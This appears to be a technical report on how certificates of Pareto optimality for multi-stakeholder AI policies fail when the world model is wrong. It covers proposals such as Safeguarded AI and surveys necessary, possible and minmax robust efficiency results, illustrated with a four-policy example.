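# Robust Pareto optimality when the world model used for certification may be wrong

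## What a certificate of Pareto optimality claims, and how a wrong model defeats it

Pareto optimality, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a standard for decisions that affect several parties with different interests. A decision is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no available alternative would serve every party at least as well and at least one party better. Economists and engineers like the standard because they can apply it without judging whose interests matter more. But because it leaves out that judgment, a typical problem has many efficient decisions, including some that heavily favor some parties over others.

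AI safety researchers have adopted Pareto optimality as a standard for systems that would act on behalf of many people. Those people want different things, so there is no single score to maximise, but designers can still ask for a plan that can't be changed to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. They can even ask for a proof that a plan meets this standard. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the world, and its reasoning can be valid while the model is wrong. In that case, everyone affected may prefer a different plan to the one that was proved optimal.

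### Terms, and four policies to try them on

A *policy* is a rule that determines what an AI system does in each situation (the optimization literature usually calls it a plan or a solution). A *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes. If policy $\pi$ is run in model $m$, each stakeholder $i$ gets a value $v_i(\pi, m)$, where higher is better. The list of these values is the policy's *return vector* in that model.

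Policy $\pi'$ *dominates* $\pi$ in model $m$ if $v_i(\pi', m) \ge v_i(\pi, m)$ for every stakeholder $i$ and the inequality is strict for at least one. Given a set $\Pi$ of available policies, a policy is *efficient* in $m$ if no policy in $\Pi$ dominates it in $m$. Efficiency therefore depends on both the model and $\Pi$, and an error in either can make a claim of efficiency false.

An *uncertainty set* is the set of models that people consider possible when they don't know which one is right, and they assume it contains the true model. The *nominal model* is the single model they would use if they ignored the uncertainty. A *certificate* is a checkable proof that a policy has a stated property relative to a model or an uncertainty set.

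Here is a small case with two stakeholders, two possible models, four policies and no lotteries over policies. The last column concerns a safety limit, used later, that requires at least 5 for each stakeholder.

| Policy | Returns in model 1 (nominal) | Returns in model 2 | Efficient in | Meets the limit of 5 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 8) | (2, 1) | model 1 | model 1 |
| R | (8, 7) | (6, 5) | neither | both |
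| S | (3, 2) | (7, 6) | model 2 | model 2 |
| T | (4, 9) | (9, 4) | both | neither |

In model 1, P dominates R and S. It does not dominate T, because the second stakeholder gets 9 from T and 8 from P, and T does not dominate P either. P and T are therefore the efficient policies under model 1.

### What the checker checks

The modern notion of a certificate comes from *certifying algorithms*. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, explains that such an algorithm returns enough extra material with its answer for a much simpler program to confirm it. Certificates are useful to the programme because they let a small, trusted program check a proof found by a powerful AI system that nobody trusts.

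Optimality claims need this more than most, because it is usually easy to confirm that a solution obeys the rules of a problem and much harder to confirm that nothing better exists. In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025) produced what they believe are the first machine-checkable proofs in multi-objective optimization. Their solver assigns true or false to variables, subject to logical constraints, while minimizing several costs, so their definition of dominance reverses the one above. Each time the solver finds a solution, it logs it and adds a constraint that excludes that solution and every other that is no better on any objective. It stops when the constraints contradict one another, which means that no solutions remain to be found.

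The proof of that contradiction is the certificate. Their main theorem implies that the logged solutions then include a representative of every efficient combination of costs. Writing out the proofs increased the running time by 14% to 29% on average, depending on the algorithm.

The same procedure works by hand on model 1. We log P and strike out every policy that P matches or beats for both stakeholders, which removes P itself, R and S. We then log T and strike it out. The list is now empty, so P and T are the efficient policies. Every step relies on the model 1 column without testing it. Likewise, the proofs of Jabs and colleagues are about a formula and a tuple of objectives. The checker cannot test whether the formula correctly describes, say, a hospital's staff rota.

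For policies that act over many steps, the standard world model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, and rewards. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, certify answers to questions such as whether some policy can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 while running into an error with probability at most 0.2. They also cover long-run average rewards. The reachability case shows where the world model enters. After some preprocessing, a policy that reaches each goal set $G_i$ with probability at least $\lambda_i$ exists exactly when there are non-negative numbers $y(s,a)$ with

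$$\sum_a y(s',a) \;\le\; \delta(s') + \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, y(s,a) \quad \text{for every non-goal state } s',$$

$$\sum_{s,a} p(G_i \mid s,a)\, y(s,a) \;\ge\; \lambda_i \quad \text{for every goal } i.$$

One can read $y(s,a)$ as the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ marks the starting state. The first inequality prevents the system from leaving a state more often than it starts or arrives there, and the second requires it to end up in each goal often enough. To check a "yes", the checker substitutes $y$ into both inequalities and confirms that they hold.

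A "no" has to cover all policies at once, so Baier and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a classical result of linear algebra. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, then a second system with the same coefficients does have one, and any solution of the second system proves that the first has none. The certificate for a "no" is therefore also a list of numbers, namely a solution of the second system.

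Certifying that a policy is Pareto optimal means certifying a "no" to the question of whether any policy meets a set of thresholds on the stakeholders' returns. "Some policy meets all the thresholds" is the negation of "every policy misses at least one". *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) builds on this duality for a much wider class of properties. If we set the thresholds at a policy's own returns and require every stakeholder to do strictly better, a certified "no" shows that no other policy is better for all stakeholders. This is slightly weaker than Pareto optimality, which also excludes policies that are better for one stakeholder and equal for the others. Excluding those takes one question per stakeholder, which asks whether any policy does strictly better for that stakeholder and at least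 as well for the others.

Both inequalities contain the transition probabilities $p$, which the checker takes as given. The stated reason for using certificates is that people have found bugs in the software that verifies probabilistic systems. A certificate protects well against those bugs, but it offers no protection against an error in $p$, because the checker will still accept a certificate that satisfies the inequalities for the wrong $p$.

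### Guarantees relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explicitly bases a research agenda on this dependence on the model. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee resting on three components. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease.

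Their formal version allows a single world model to contain a whole uncertainty set, because it defines a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. The model must also cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

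They grade world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics are at level 4. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but acknowledges that they remain hard to build. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can build one that deserves trust.

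A verifier can check a limit on outcomes, such as "at least 5 for each stakeholder", by evaluating one policy in the model and comparing the result with the limit. To check that the policy is efficient, it also has to consider every alternative policy. The formal definition allows a specification to include this comparison, returning 1 if the policy is efficient in the model and 0 otherwise. But the best-known proposal in this family that asks for a Pareto-optimal policy does not put that requirement in the specification.

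### A bargain struck inside the model

In December 2022, David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) sketched a pipeline for building one very capable system on behalf of many parties in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People and AI services together write a formal world model, and stakeholders express their wishes in its language. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) then finds policies that do well in the model under various weightings of those wishes. A *bargaining solver* "calculates the utility to each stakeholder of deploying each policy" and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. The stakeholders review the result and decide by some kind of vote whether to deploy it.

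In a roadmap for a prototype, published in May 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues propose that the solver use Nash bargaining, which picks the option that maximises the product of the stakeholders' gains over the *disagreement point*, or what each would get if the talks broke down. If all gains are positive, that option is Pareto-optimal in the model, since any option that dominated it would have a larger product. Where options are discrete, the solver would first list the Pareto-optimal ones and then choose probabilities for mixing them. The existing two-player code sets the disagreement point by assuming that a randomly drawn stakeholder decides alone.

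With the disagreement point at zero, the products in model 1 are 72 for P, 56 for R, 36 for T and 6 for S. A Nash solver that believes model 1 picks P by a wide margin. (Lotteries would not change that. Shifting any probability from P to T lowers the product.)

In the original post, davidad notes that the formal world model "is really a large class of world models", but the solver needs a single utility for each stakeholder and policy, so the values across the class must somehow be reduced to one. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, describes tools for computing the expected value in the worst case over the models. Applying these to the bargain would mean ranking policies by their worst-case values, which the optimization literature studies as minmax robust efficiency.

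Kolly and Segerie also say that the certificate in this architecture would prove that the policy respects the stakeholders' desiderata with a probability in a stated interval. So the proof about the desiderata is meant to hold across the whole class of models, while the Pareto optimality of the bargain depends on whatever utilities the solver received. This seems to be an asymmetry in the design, and it is easy to miss when both claims are called formal guarantees.

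According to a March 2024 note at the top of the post, the Safeguarded AI programme has made it largely outdated, but the programme kept the bargaining step. Its 2024 thesis asks for bargaining solutions that could help train certifiable systems with several objectives. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from October of that year, invites frameworks that explore the Pareto frontier (the set of efficient return vectors) by reinforcement learning from stored data and find a policy that implements the bargaining solution. The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports moving £18 million from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and verification. It still lists bargaining solutions, now including cases where information about the stakeholders' preferences is incomplete.

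### The same certificate in model 2

Suppose the solver picks P, a checker confirms that P is efficient in model 1, and the world works like model 2. The stakeholders receive 2 and 1. All three other policies would have given both of them more, including S, which was the worst policy for both in model 1 and is the Nash choice in model 2, with a product of 42. The proof that P is efficient in model 1 is still valid.

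Requiring a policy to be efficient in both models doesn't ensure that it meets a safety specification. In this example, one policy, T, is efficient whichever model is true. But if each stakeholder must get at least 5, T fails in both models, because the first stakeholder gets 4 in model 1 and the second gets 4 in model 2. A certificate of efficiency in every model would be valid for T, but useless to a stakeholder who needs at least 5.

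R is the only policy that meets the limit in both models. But P dominates it in model 1 and S dominates it in model 2, so R cannot get an efficiency certificate in either. Even someone who is sure the uncertainty set is correct could not infer efficiency from safety in this example, or safety from efficiency.

The order of the checks also matters. Suppose a verifier first discards every policy that breaks the limit in either model, and a bargaining solver then chooses from the rest. Only R remains, so it is trivially efficient among the available policies in both models, even though no return in the table has changed. We therefore learn almost nothing from an efficiency claim unless we know which policies were compared.

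### How a model can be wrong

The mildest errors are in the *parameters*, where the model has the right states, actions and causal links but some of the numbers are off, such as a transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ estimated from too little data. Errors in *structure*, such as a missing causal link or an omitted variable, are more fundamental. Interpretability does not eliminate either kind. Dalrymple warns in a thesis footnote that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, and that in areas such as crime both the parameters and the overall structure can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law alone.

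Verifying the model mostly moves the problem elsewhere. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) considers world models that are ordinary programs, which a checker accepts only if they reproduce the declared dynamics exactly. Planning with such a program adds no prediction error of its own. According to the paper, any remaining error lies in the specification, which is what people declared, or in perception, which is how the system maps its observations onto the declared terms. The checker will therefore accept a program that faithfully implements a false declaration. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, covers more sources of error. Errors may start in observations, memory, dynamics, evaluation, execution or feedback, and good predictive accuracy alone does not show that decisions based on the model are safe.

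*Missing actions* can invalidate a certificate even when every number in the model is correct. Suppose the example has a fifth policy U, with returns of (10, 9) in model 1, that nobody thought of. If model 1 is true and the entries for P, R, S and T are accurate, P is still not efficient, because U dominates it. In the prototype of Turan and colleagues, experts or policymakers supply the list of options. The hope is that the exercise will also bring up options nobody had considered, but it will surely miss some. Including unavailable options is harmless as long as the certified policy is available, because a policy that is efficient among a larger set of options remains efficient when others are removed.

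A model can also have *missing outcomes*, which are things that stakeholders care about but the model leaves out. The same roadmap proposes asking participants which features of a decision matter to them, turning each feature into a measurable quantity (the Gini coefficient for fairness, for example) and having them weight the results. A concern that no participant mentions gets no weight. If P had an unlisted side effect that lowered each stakeholder's return by 2, P's true returns in model 1 would be (7, 6), and R would dominate it.

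Leaving out an entire stakeholder does much less damage to the certificate. Suppose P is efficient for two people, and a third person's returns are then counted. Any policy that now dominates P must give the first two exactly the same returns as P, since otherwise it would already have dominated P for those two. Barring such exact ties, P keeps its certificate however badly the third person fares. The certificate survives because efficiency is a weak requirement, and leaving the third person out may still harm them.

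An uncertainty set is the natural way to handle doubt about parameters, and it can also handle doubt about structure if someone writes down the alternative structures. The theory usually assumes that the true model is in the set. Kolly and Segerie hope only for a set large enough that reality is not too far from it, and they grant that working with sets of models does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns. Ammann would also compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs and flag anomalies. That could well expose a world that behaves like model 2. It would miss U, because a system that never tries a policy produces no data about it, and it would miss any outcome that nobody measures.

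## Theorems on policies that are efficient in every possible model

P's certificate covered only model 1, so it guaranteed nothing in model 2. The most direct repair is to require a policy that is efficient in every model in the uncertainty set. If the set contains the true model, such a policy is efficient in the true model too. The weakest requirement would be efficiency in at least one model in the set, but P meets that requirement, so it does not guarantee efficiency in the true model.

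Write $E(m)$ for the set of policies that are efficient in model $m$, and $\mathcal U$ for the uncertainty set. Then

$$\text{efficient in every model} = \bigcap_{m \in \mathcal U} E(m), \qquad \text{efficient in some model} = \bigcup_{m \in \mathcal U} E(m).$$

In the four-policy table, the intersection contains only T, and the union contains P, S and T. If T were unavailable, no policy would be efficient in both models. Adding a model to the uncertainty set can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. So a modeller who widens the set to make it more likely to include the true model also makes it less likely that any policy is efficient in every model.

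### The names

Both ideas come from work on linear programs with several objectives. Bitran (1979), in *Linear Multiple Objective Problems with Interval Coefficients*, a technical report that became a journal article in 1980, studied problems where each objective coefficient is known only to within an interval. Bitran took as solutions the points that are efficient for every choice of coefficients within the intervals, and noted that the objectives could be the utilities of several decision makers, as they are in this report. According to *New conditions for testing necessarily/possibly efficiency of non-degenerate basic solutions*, by Henriques, Inuiguchi and colleagues, Inuiguchi and Kume named these points "necessarily efficient" in 1989. They also studied points that are efficient for at least one choice, which they called "possibly efficient". Inuiguchi and Sakawa (1996), in *Possible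 and necessary efficiency in possibilistic multiobjective linear programming problems*, extended both notions to fuzzy coefficients, for which efficiency is a matter of degree, whereas with intervals a point is either possibly efficient or not.

Robust optimization, the study of decisions that hold up across a set of scenarios, has its own names for the same two properties. A solution is "highly robust efficient" if it is efficient in every scenario and "flimsily robust efficient" if it is efficient in at least one. Dranichak and Wiecek (2019), in *On highly robust efficient solutions to uncertain multiobjective linear programs*, use the first name for what Bitran's successors call necessary efficiency.

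### When a policy that is efficient in every model exists

If one stakeholder's return from each policy is the same in all the models, and exactly one policy gives that stakeholder the highest return, then that policy is efficient in every model. No other policy can dominate it, because every other policy gives this stakeholder strictly less in every model.

Two examples from Bitran show why the best policy has to be unique. Each plan is a point $(x_1, x_2)$. The second stakeholder's return is $x_2$ in both models, and the first stakeholder's return is $x_1$ in one model and $-x_1$ in the other. If the available plans are the points on the line from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the second stakeholder gets 0 from all of them. The first stakeholder's best plan is $(1,0)$ in one model and $(-1,0)$ in the other, so no plan is efficient in both. If the plans instead fill the triangle with corners $(-1,0)$,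 $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the second stakeholder has a unique best plan, $(0,1)$, which is efficient in both models.

Some objectives are free of uncertainty. A traveller may know the exact length of each route but not how long the journey will take. But the condition rarely helps when the objectives belong to different people, because each person's return usually depends on how the world responds to the policy, which is where the models differ. Even when the condition holds, the policy it yields is one stakeholder's favourite, chosen without regard for anyone else. Suppose we add a third stakeholder to the table, who gets 1 from S and 0 from the other policies in both models. S is now efficient in both models, although P would give each of the other two stakeholders 6 more in model 1. S would still be efficient in both models if the third stakeholder gained only a thousandth of a unit from it.

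Without such a condition, much depends on how wide the uncertainty is. Henriques and colleagues write that in most situations necessarily efficient solutions may not exist, whereas there are usually infinitely many possibly efficient ones. Hladík tested the effect of wider uncertainty in *On necessarily efficient solutions in interval multiobjective linear programming* (2010), using random linear problems with two, four or six objectives. For each problem, he set every coefficient to the midpoint of its interval and took as candidates the best plan for each objective alone and the best plan for their sum. The midpoints lay between −10 and 10. When coefficients could deviate from them by at most 0.01, 96% of the 2,250 candidates were efficient for every choice of coefficients. The share fell to 50% with deviations of up to 0.1 and to zero with deviations of up to 1.

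Other plans in those problems might have passed, so the zero pass rate does not prove that no plan was efficient in every possible model. Still, the candidates were the plans a sensible analyst would try first, and an error of 1 on coefficients of that size would be small in most models of an economy or a society. Candidates passed more often when there were more objectives. In the largest problems, with deviations of up to 0.1, 5% passed with two objectives and 29% with six. This is to be expected, since each additional stakeholder is another person whom a policy must not make worse off if it is to dominate the candidate.

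Where such plans exist, they can also be hard to find by local search. When the coefficients of a linear problem are known, its efficient points form one connected set, so algorithms can search by moving from one efficient corner to a neighbouring one. Bitran constructed a problem with four objectives in which only two points are efficient for every choice of coefficients, and the two are not neighbours. The search can still be limited to corners because, as with known coefficients, if any point is efficient for every choice of coefficients, some corner is too.

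### Efficient everywhere and still a poor choice

A standard example in robust optimization is a traveller who cares about time and cost and must choose between a route through the city centre and one around it. On a normal day the central route is much faster (for example, 20 minutes instead of 60) and costs slightly more. During a festival the central route takes a minute longer than the outer one, but a change in tolls makes the outer route extremely expensive. The outer route is efficient in both scenarios because it is slightly cheaper on normal days and slightly faster during the festival, yet hardly anyone would choose it. Dominance doesn't depend on the size of gains and losses, so a trivial advantage in each scenario is enough to make a policy efficient in all of them, even if it is much worse in every other respect.

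The opposite failure is a sensible policy that is efficient in no scenario, and R is a case of it. P in model 1 and S in model 2 beat it by only 1 for each stakeholder, but in the other model P gives each stakeholder 4 less than R, and S gives each 5 less. Someone who doesn't know which model is true has good reason to pick R, and no single rival is at least as good as R for both stakeholders in both models. A designer might think it harmless to begin by discarding every policy that is not efficient in some model. That step would throw R away. (Minmax robust efficiency, which compares policies by their worst outcomes, would keep it.)

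R's exclusion also depends on the set containing only two models. If we add a third model in which every return is the average of the returns in models 1 and 2, R yields (7, 6) in it, compared with (6.5, 6.5) for T, (5.5, 4.5) for P and (5, 4) for S, so R is efficient in the third model.

T happens to remain efficient in all three, but averaging can also make an efficient policy inefficient. Suppose one policy returns (10, 0) in one model and (0, 10) in another, while a rival returns (6, 6) in both. The first policy is efficient in each model, but in the average model it returns (5, 5) and the rival dominates it. A policy certified as efficient in two models may therefore be inefficient in a model between them.

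### Testing efficiency when the returns are linear

Checking T in a table of four policies and two models takes six comparisons. The theorems on computation cover problems with infinitely many plans and infinitely many models, where such a table can't be written out. In these problems, a plan is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers that satisfies linear constraints $Ax \le b$. Each stakeholder's return is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the weights form one row of a matrix $C$, so $Cx$ is the return vector.

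Policies in a Markov decision process can fit this form if $x$ is the list of expected action counts from the certificates of Baier and colleagues. The rewards are then the entries of $C$, and the transition probabilities appear in the constraints. The theorems let $C$ vary and hold the constraints fixed, so they cover uncertainty about how much outcomes are worth to the stakeholders, but not uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

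Suppose first that $C$ is known, and that we want to know whether a particular plan $x^*$ is efficient. Let $A_P$ contain the rows of $A$ for the constraints that $x^*$ meets with equality. The *normal cone* at $x^*$ is

$$N(x^*) = \{A_P^{T} u : u \ge 0\}.$$

The cone $N(x^*)$ contains exactly the objectives $c$ for which $x^*$ maximises $c \cdot x$ over the available plans. The plan $x^*$ is efficient exactly when there are weights $\lambda_k > 0$, one per stakeholder, such that $C^{T}\lambda$ lies in $N(x^*)$, which means that $x^*$ maximises the weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns. Together, $\lambda$ and $u$ serve as a certificate of efficiency, since a checker only has to confirm that $C^{T}\lambda = A_P^{T}u$. If no such weights exist, the plan can move in some direction $d$ that breaks no constraint ($A_P d \le 0$) and makes some stakeholder better off and nobody worse off.

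Hladík works through a small example, taken from Inuiguchi and Sakawa, in which the objective coefficients vary. The constraints are $3x_1 + 4x_2 \le 42$, $3x_1 + x_2 \le 24$, $x_2 \le 9$ and $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$, and the plan is (6, 6). It meets the first two constraints with equality, so the normal cone consists of the vectors between (3, 4) and (3, 1). For such a vector, the second entry divided by the first is between 1/3 and 4/3.

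| | Value per unit of $x_1$ | Value per unit of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 2 to 3 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 3 to 4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Weighted sum, weights 2 and 1 | 7 to 10 | 3.5 to 5.8 |

In the last row, the ratio of the second entry to the first is at least 3.5/10 = 0.35 and at most 5.8/7, or about 0.83. Both bounds are between 1/3 and 4/3, so whatever the true coefficients are, the weighted sum is in the normal cone and (6, 6) is efficient. The weights 2 and 1 are enough to prove this for infinitely many models.

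The proof is short because a single set of weights works for all the coefficients. Efficiency in every model requires only that each choice of coefficients has some suitable weights, which can differ from one choice to the next. In Hladík's experiments, when coefficients could deviate by at most 0.01, the search for a single set of weights recognised 99% of the candidates that were efficient for every choice of coefficients. With deviations of up to 0.1, it recognised 72% overall and only 18% in the largest problems. Proving that the missed candidates were efficient took more work.

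### Why intervals make the test hard

To see where the extra work comes from, imagine trying to refute the claim that $x^*$ is efficient throughout. We pick a direction $d$ and look for coefficients under which moving in that direction harms nobody and helps somebody. The most favourable coefficients are easy to identify. If $d$ increases $x_j$, put every stakeholder's coefficient on $x_j$ at its upper bound, and if $d$ decreases $x_j$, put them all at their lower bounds. If the move fails under those coefficients, it fails under all the others. So $x^*$ is efficient for every choice of coefficients exactly when no direction $d$ satisfies

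$$A_P\, d \le 0, \qquad C_c\, d + C_\Delta |d| \ge 0 \ \text{ with at least one strict inequality},$$

where $C_c$ holds the midpoints of the intervals, $C_\Delta$ holds half their widths, and $|d|$ is $d$ with the minus signs removed.

Bitran used this observation to reduce the infinite family of models to at most $2^n$ extreme ones. The reduction works because each coefficient can vary independently. In the earlier example of (10, 0) and (0, 10), one return rises as the other falls, which is why checking the two end models missed the average.

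The absolute values make the conditions hard to test. Once we fix the sign of each entry of $d$, the conditions become linear and a computer can test them quickly. But there are $2^n$ sign patterns, about a thousand for $n = 10$ and about a billion for $n = 30$.

A method that always avoids this explosion is unlikely to exist. Hladík's 2012 paper, *Complexity of necessary efficiency in interval LP and MOLP*, proved that testing whether a plan is efficient for all coefficients is *co-NP-complete*, even with only one objective, where "efficient" simply means optimal. No known algorithm solves co-NP-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

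The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. Given a certain kind of matrix $M$, the problem is to decide whether there is a vector $x$ such that every entry of $Mx$ lies between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of the entries of $x$ add up to more than 1. Hladík builds a one-objective linear program in which such a vector exists exactly when some direction improves on $x^*$ for some allowed coefficients. A fast test of whether $x^*$ is efficient for all allowed coefficients would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

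With one objective, the problem is easier when $x^*$ is a *non-degenerate basic solution*, a corner of the feasible set where exactly as many constraints meet as there are variables. The possible objectives form a box, and the algorithm must check whether the whole box fits inside the normal cone at $x^*$. At such a corner the cone has only $n$ flat sides, and inverting one matrix gives an inequality for each side. For each inequality, the algorithm sets every coefficient to the bound that makes the inequality hardest to satisfy, then checks whether it still holds. This takes $n$ checks instead of $2^n$. When more constraints meet at the corner, the number of sides can grow exponentially, so this shortcut is no longer available.

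With several objectives, the problem becomes hard again, even at non-degenerate corners. Hladík showed that it stays hard when only one objective has uncertain coefficients, provided the number of objectives can grow with the number of variables. So knowing most stakeholders' values exactly doesn't make the test tractable. Deciding whether some plan is efficient for every choice of coefficients is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP (defined below).

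### The easy test for efficiency in some model

To show that $x^*$ is efficient for at least one choice of coefficients, a prover can choose the coefficients and the stakeholders' weights together, and this makes the problem much simpler. For given weights $\lambda$, the vector $C^{T}\lambda$ can take any value between $\underline{C}^{T}\lambda$ and $\overline{C}^{T}\lambda$, where $\underline{C}$ and $\overline{C}$ hold the lower and upper bounds. It is therefore enough to find $\lambda$ and $u$ with

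$$\underline{C}^{T}\lambda \;\le\; A_P^{T}u \;\le\; \overline{C}^{T}\lambda, \qquad u \ge 0, \quad \lambda_k \ge 1 \text{ for every } k.$$

Inuiguchi and Sakawa (1996) showed that the question reduces to whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, which can be decided in polynomial time. A solution certifies a "yes", and Farkas' lemma again supplies a certificate for a "no". Unfortunately, this easily certified property is possible efficiency, which P has. Possible efficiency can complement other tests, and Hladík (2017), in *On relation of possibly efficiency and robust counterparts*, found that it is closely related to the standard robust-optimization treatment of uncertain costs. But on its own it doesn't show how a policy will perform if the chosen coefficients are wrong.

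### Short refutations and long proofs

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It belongs to co-NP if every "no" has one. The co-NP-complete questions are the hardest in co-NP, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every other question in the class.

If a plan is not efficient for every choice of coefficients, a direction $d$ in which to change it gives a short proof. The checker sets the coefficients to the values most favourable to $d$ and confirms that the move harms nobody and helps somebody. If every plan that is efficient for all coefficients also had a short proof of its efficiency, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. We should therefore expect some plans to be efficient in every model but have no proof of this that is short enough to use.

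This is a difficulty for Dalrymple's plan to have a trusted checker confirm proofs from an untrusted AI system. The plan works well when proofs are short but hard to find. If the shortest proof is too long to write down, a more capable prover doesn't help.

Hladík's theorem is about the worst case, though, and easy instances such as (6, 6) are common when the intervals are narrow. Deciding whether a set of logical constraints is contradictory is also co-NP-complete in general, yet the solvers of Jabs and colleagues produce usable proofs of contradiction for practical problems. The theorem is a good reason not to promise a certificate for every policy that is efficient in every model, but a much weaker reason to give up on certifying particular policies.

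*Interval Multiobjective Linear Programming* (Hladík, 2025) gives the same classification as the 2012 paper, in which testing efficiency for all coefficients is hard and testing it for at least one choice of coefficients takes polynomial time. This classification alone does not settle two narrower questions that the 2012 paper left open. The first is how hard it is to test efficiency for all coefficients at a non-degenerate corner when the number of objectives is fixed, for example at two. The second is how hard it is to decide whether any plan is efficient for all coefficients when the feasible set is bounded, since the 2012 proof that this problem is hard uses an unbounded set. Bargains between two parties fall under the first question, and most real planning problems fall under the second because their budgets are finite.

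## Theorems on efficiency judged by worst outcomes

Sometimes no policy is efficient in every model, and where one exists it may be like T, which leaves one stakeholder with 4 whichever model is true. The usual goal in robust optimization is instead a policy whose worst outcomes are as good as possible. With one objective, this means choosing the policy whose lowest return over the uncertainty set is highest. Researchers call this *minmax* robustness because they usually work with costs and minimise the largest one. If there are finitely many policies and models, such a policy always exists, however much the models differ.

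With several stakeholders, a policy may not have a clear worst case. R has an obvious one, since both stakeholders get less under model 2 than under model 1. T has none, because model 1 is worse for the first stakeholder (4 instead of 9) and model 2 is worse for the second. Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2017), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization*, point out that the worst case is well defined only once someone has decided how to prioritise the objectives, and Pareto optimality doesn't specify those priorities.

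Researchers have proposed three definitions of *minmax robust efficiency* that get around this problem, and they don't always agree. (Averages, regret and "light" robustness soften or replace the worst-case comparison, and the next section takes them up.)

### Worst values, outcome sets and averages

The *point-based* version takes each stakeholder's worst value separately:

$$w_i(\pi) = \min_{m \in \mathcal U} v_i(\pi, m).$$

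A policy $\pi$ is point-based efficient if no available policy has a vector of worst values that dominates $w(\pi)$. Kuroiwa and Lee introduced this version in 2012, according to *The relationship between multi-objective robustness concepts and set-valued optimization* (Ide, Köbis and colleagues, 2014). In the four-policy table, the worst-value vectors are (2, 1) for P, (6, 5) for R, (3, 2) for S and (4, 4) for T. R has the highest worst value for both stakeholders, so only R is point-based efficient.

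Point-based efficiency works well with safety limits. If the true model is in the uncertainty set, stakeholder $i$ is guaranteed at least $w_i(\pi)$, so the limit of 5 per stakeholder is a condition on the worst-value vector. Any policy whose worst values dominate those of a safe policy is also safe. So if any policy on a finite list meets the limit, some point-based efficient policy does too.

The drawback is that the worst-value vector may describe an impossible outcome. In each model, T gives one stakeholder 4 and the other 9, so its worst-value vector, (4, 4), never occurs. Bokrantz and Fredriksson object that the point-based version guards against several misfortunes at once even when they can't occur together, and so produces worse plans under realistic errors.

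Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel (2014), in *Minmax robustness for multi-objective optimization problems*, extended the worst-case idea differently. Their *set-based* version compares whole sets of outcomes. Let $F(\pi)$ be the set of return vectors that $\pi$ yields across the uncertainty set. A rival $\pi'$ defeats $\pi$ if every outcome of $\pi'$ dominates some outcome of $\pi$:

$$F(\pi') \subseteq F(\pi) + (\mathbb{R}^k_{\ge} \setminus \{0\}),$$

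where $k$ is the number of stakeholders and the set in brackets contains every list of $k$ non-negative numbers except the list of zeros. A policy is set-based efficient if no rival defeats it.

R defeats P and S because both of R's outcomes, (8, 7) and (6, 5), dominate P's (2, 1) and S's (3, 2). No rival defeats R, because each has an outcome that dominates neither of R's, namely P's (2, 1), S's (3, 2) and T's (4, 9).

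Like R, T is set-based efficient. T's outcomes are (4, 9) and (9, 4), and P's (2, 1), S's (3, 2) and R's (8, 7) do not dominate either of them. R's (8, 7) gives the second stakeholder less than (4, 9) does and the first stakeholder less than (9, 4) does.

The *hull-based* version, which Bokrantz and Fredriksson propose, also lets a rival win by dominating averages of a policy's outcomes. It replaces $F(\pi)$ on the right-hand side with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the outcomes. These averages are the expected returns of $\pi$ under every assignment of probabilities to the models. Hull-based efficiency is therefore the same as set-based efficiency when the uncertainty covers the probabilities of the models as well as the models themselves.

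T also passes this test. Its hull is the line segment from (4, 9) to (9, 4), where the two returns always add up to 13. R's outcome (8, 7) dominates the midpoint (6.5, 6.5). But the returns in its outcome (6, 5) add up to only 11, so that outcome dominates nothing on the segment, and this rules out R as a rival. The outcomes (2, 1) and (3, 2) rule out P and S for the same reason. R passes because every point in its hull gives the first stakeholder at least 6, while each rival has an outcome that gives that stakeholder less than 6.

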